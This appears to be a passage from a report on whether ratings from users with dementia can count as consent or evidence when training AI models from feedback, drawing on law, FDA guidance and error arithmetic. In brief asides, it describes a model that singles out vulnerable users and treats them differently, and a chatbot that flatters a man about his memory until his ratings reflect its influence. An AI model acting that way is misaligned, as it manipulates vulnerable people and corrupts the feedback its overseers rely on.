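Bromwich and Millum argue that even one decision raises two questions. They describe Medhi, an invented man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to do so again. He can't remember the difference between blood and plasma for long enough to compare the two kinds of donation, so a strict test would find him unable to consent, which seems wrong. Medhi also has leukaemia and is convinced that a risky early-stage drug trial he could join will cure him, so letting him decide alone whether to join seems wrong too.

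Their solution is to separate the power to consent from the right not to be overruled for one's own good. They think the ability to value things is enough for the power to consent, whereas the right not to be overruled requires the ability to take responsibility for one's decisions. Medhi's agreement to give blood would then count as consent, but the people caring for him could still keep him out of the trial. This suggests that a developer could take a confused user's approval seriously and still refuse to train a model to give dangerous advice that he approves of.

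In June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges drew a somewhat similar distinction when they unanimously overruled Cheshire West, the court's 2014 decision on confinement. Northern Ireland's attorney general had asked whether the wishes and feelings expressed by people who lack capacity could count as consent to confinement (Hall, 2026, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*). Someone who can't decide where to live or what care to have may still be able to give valid consent to confinement, according to Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Supreme Court overhauls deprivation of liberty test in landmark judgment*.

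Disability charities reacted to the judgment with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*. Practitioners had used the 2014 test to decide when legal safeguards applied. One risk is that staff will mistake resignation for consent. Similarly, a user may press thumbs-up because he agrees or because he has given up arguing.

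The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, wants to go much further than English law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), it rejects removing people's legal power to decide because of a diagnosis, a bad decision or a failed test of decision-making. It argues that such tests discriminate against disabled people and assume that assessors can accurately judge how someone's mind works. It says governments should instead support people and respect their right to take risks and make mistakes.

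If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, the committee asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. In the terms of dementia research, this moves the question from the proxy-proxy perspective towards the proxy-patient one. But it may not settle a conflict between a person's own wishes. For example, the father wants to keep living at home and doesn't want reminders, but missed pills could put him in hospital. Skowron, a legal scholar, notes that the committee has given little guidance on the new standard, and warns against assuming that the "best" interpretation is simply the most accurate one.

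### What US drug regulators accept

Making a decision for a patient is different from measuring how they feel. Someone has to decide on the patient's treatment, but a proxy doesn't have to make up a score for pain that only the patient can feel. The US Food and Drug Administration is strict about such scores in *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), its guidance on measuring how patients in trials feel and function.

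The FDA discourages proxy-reported measures, which it defines as someone reporting a patient's experiences as if they were the patient. This definition describes the proxy-patient perspective and covers the proxy version of the DEMQOL. If patients can't give valid and reliable reports, the FDA recommends that observers report behaviour they can see. For example, a carer would record that a patient cried on three mornings, not how the patient would have rated his mood.

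This seems to conflict with Engel and colleagues' advice to use the proxy-patient wording for people who can no longer answer, but the aims differ. A company that wants to show a drug works needs evidence that doesn't depend on a carer's guess. A researcher who wants the patient's outlook may accept a guess, knowing that proxies tend to guess too low. Observation also has a drawback, because a patient can be lonely without showing it.

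The FDA still counts an answer as the patient's own if an assistant reads the questions aloud or marks the form without interpreting the answers. By that standard, a daughter can press the thumbs-down button for her father as long as she doesn't decide for him what he meant.

The guidance is nonbinding and doesn't cover AI training. A developer who followed its reasoning would record that a user repeated a question or abandoned a task, rather than ask an annotator to guess which button the user would have pressed.

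### When the aim is accuracy

If a rating matters only as evidence, because the question is how someone is doing and not what he has a right to choose, a developer can compare sources by their expected error. In the earlier two-rater model, a rating is the true state θ plus a bias b and random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings misses θ by b plus the average of the random errors. Those errors average zero in expectation, so when we square the miss, the cross term disappears:

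expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The source with the smaller total error, counting both bias and random error, is more accurate. For example, if self-reports run 2 points too high with random errors of 6 points, and proxy ratings run 4 points too low with random errors of 5 points, self-reports are slightly more accurate.

| Ratings from each source | Self-report | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 + 36 = 40 | 16 + 25 = 41 |
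| Four | 4 + 9 = 13 | 16 + 6.25 = 22.25 |
| Four, if the self-report bias is 5 | 25 + 9 = 34 | 22.25 |

With one rating each, the self-report and the proxy are about equally accurate. Asking four times favours the self-report, because repetition reduces only the random error. The proxy becomes the better source once the self-report bias exceeds about 3.6.

The formula assumes that the random errors are independent, so four ratings on one bad afternoon are much less informative than four on different days. σ is the scatter in repeated ratings of the same state, not the spread between patients, which most studies report as a standard deviation.

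The biases have to come from outside evidence, since disagreement between the two raters reveals only the gap between them. In the first two rows of the table that gap is 6 points. With four ratings from each source, the same gap could lead to opposite choices:

| Self-report bias | Proxy bias | Self-report error | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 9 | 42.25 |
| +2 | −4 | 13 | 22.25 |
| +5 | −1 | 34 | 7.25 |

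A developer who assumes that the clinician is unbiased has already decided to trust the clinician over the patient. If the two disagree about whether the patient took their pills, a dispenser that logs each dose could show who is biased and by how much. But a patient who understands a question about their own feelings and answers it honestly has almost no bias, by definition.

Using both sources can be better than choosing one. If the errors are independent, the average of one self-report and one proxy rating has a bias of −1 and a variance of 15.25. Its mean squared error is therefore 16.25, far below the 40 or 41 for a single rating from either source. The biases partly cancel because they run in opposite directions. If proxies were 4 points too high instead of too low, averaging four ratings from each source would give an error of about 12.8, hardly better than the 13 from four self-reports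 alone.

Averaging answers makes no sense when the answers are choices. If the father refuses a reminder and his daughter wants him to have one, averaging their answers doesn't give the most accurate one.

### Discounting users who seem impaired

Developers may find it hard to apply the accuracy rule by detecting impaired users and giving their ratings less weight, because such users may be rare. An estimated 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users have possible psychosis or mania, though this figure doesn't cover dementia. At that rate, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate detector would not be impaired.

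Suppose it catches 99% of impaired users and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. In a million users, 700 are impaired:

- impaired users flagged: 0.99 × 700 = 693
- unimpaired users flagged: 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993

The detector flags about 14 unimpaired people for each impaired one, so 6.5% of the people it flags are impaired. To flag equal numbers of impaired and unimpaired people, it would have to clear about 99.93% of unimpaired users. In an app where 30% of users were impaired, the original detector would correctly flag about 42 people for each false alarm. The detector could therefore be useful in a dementia service but nearly useless in a general chatbot.

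Even perfect detection of impaired raters would barely improve the pooled reward. If 0.07% of raters always chose the harmful answer and the rest chose it 30% of the time, removing the impaired raters would lower the harmful answer's share of the votes by 0.05 percentage points. The greater danger is a model that recognises vulnerable users and treats them differently, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

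Partial down-weighting may not help with that either. Suppose a reward model can identify impaired users from the conversation and learns a separate reward for them. Halving the weight of their ratings halves their influence on everyone else, but the reward that best fits their own choices stays the same. Dropping their ratings entirely would remove the incentive to satisfy those choices, but also the evidence of what these users enjoy, what confuses them and what hurts them. The model would have to infer this from other people's preferences.

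Flagging people also creates a sensitive record, because the company has to infer a health condition from private conversations, often without the user knowing. The record could leak, and advertisers or insurers might want it. Someone who asks about a mother's dementia, writes in a second language or repeats questions out of worry could be wrongly flagged, and would probably have no way to contest it.

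Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody can establish that a person lacks capacity merely from their age, appearance or condition, or from behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. The UN committee also objects to judging people by diagnosis. These principles concern personal decisions, not the weighting of training data, but a blanket discount would make the same mistake by treating a man's opinion of a joke as suspect because he is wrong about his memory.

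### A procedure for training data

The research suggests judging each rating separately instead of classifying users as reliable or unreliable. The procedure below is an inference from clinical studies, law and philosophy. Nobody appears to have tested it on ratings by people with dementia.

1. **Classify the question.** Decide whether the rating expresses a feeling, an everyday preference, a belief about a fact or a high-stakes choice. If it could express several, ask the user a simple follow-up question, such as "Was this answer wrong, or did you not like it?"
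2. **Check the reliability of the answer.** For preferences, show the same pair again on another day with the order reversed, and offer a "can't say" button. For facts, look for a record. For a high-stakes choice, check that the user can explain the main consequence in his own words, after as much help as he needs.
3. **Check the model's influence.** Look at what the model told the user before he gave the rating. The UN committee treats deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence when one person helps another to decide, and a chatbot that has spent weeks telling a man his memory is fine deserves the same suspicion. Ask again in a fresh conversation, with neutral wording and any reliable record in view.
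4. **Keep, supplement or set aside the rating.** Keep ratings of feelings and everyday preferences that pass the checks. Supplement a rating with records, observations or a proxy's view if it concerns a fact or a serious risk, and store each source separately so that nobody later mistakes a relative's opinion for the user's. Set a rating aside if the user misunderstood the task, a record contradicts it or the model seems to have produced it.

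Setting a rating aside should mean leaving it out, not counting it as a vote for the other answer, because a rater who misunderstood the buttons hasn't expressed the opposite preference.

These checks cost money and take users' time, so a developer couldn't apply them to every thumbs-up. They would make most sense for answers about health, money, memory and relationships, where mistakes are serious and users may not notice them. If the developer selects answers by topic, it also doesn't have to guess which users have dementia. Everyone who rates such answers should get the follow-up questions, since people without dementia misjudge their abilities too.

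Suppose the father gives a thumbs-up to "Your memory sounds fine, so you don't need a pill reminder" and, when asked a follow-up question, says the answer was a relief. The developer can keep this as a report of how he felt. But his relief is not evidence that his memory is fine, and the dispenser recorded 12 missed doses last month, so the developer should leave his approval of the factual claim out of the training data.

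His refusal of a reminder is a separate question. If he is shown the dispenser's record and given a plain explanation, he might accept the reminder. He might also say that he knows he misses pills, understands that he could become ill and would still rather not have a machine nagging him. In that case, his chatbot should stop offering reminders. The developer could use the exchange to train a model to state the risk accurately and accept an informed refusal, but not to tell other users that their memory is fine.
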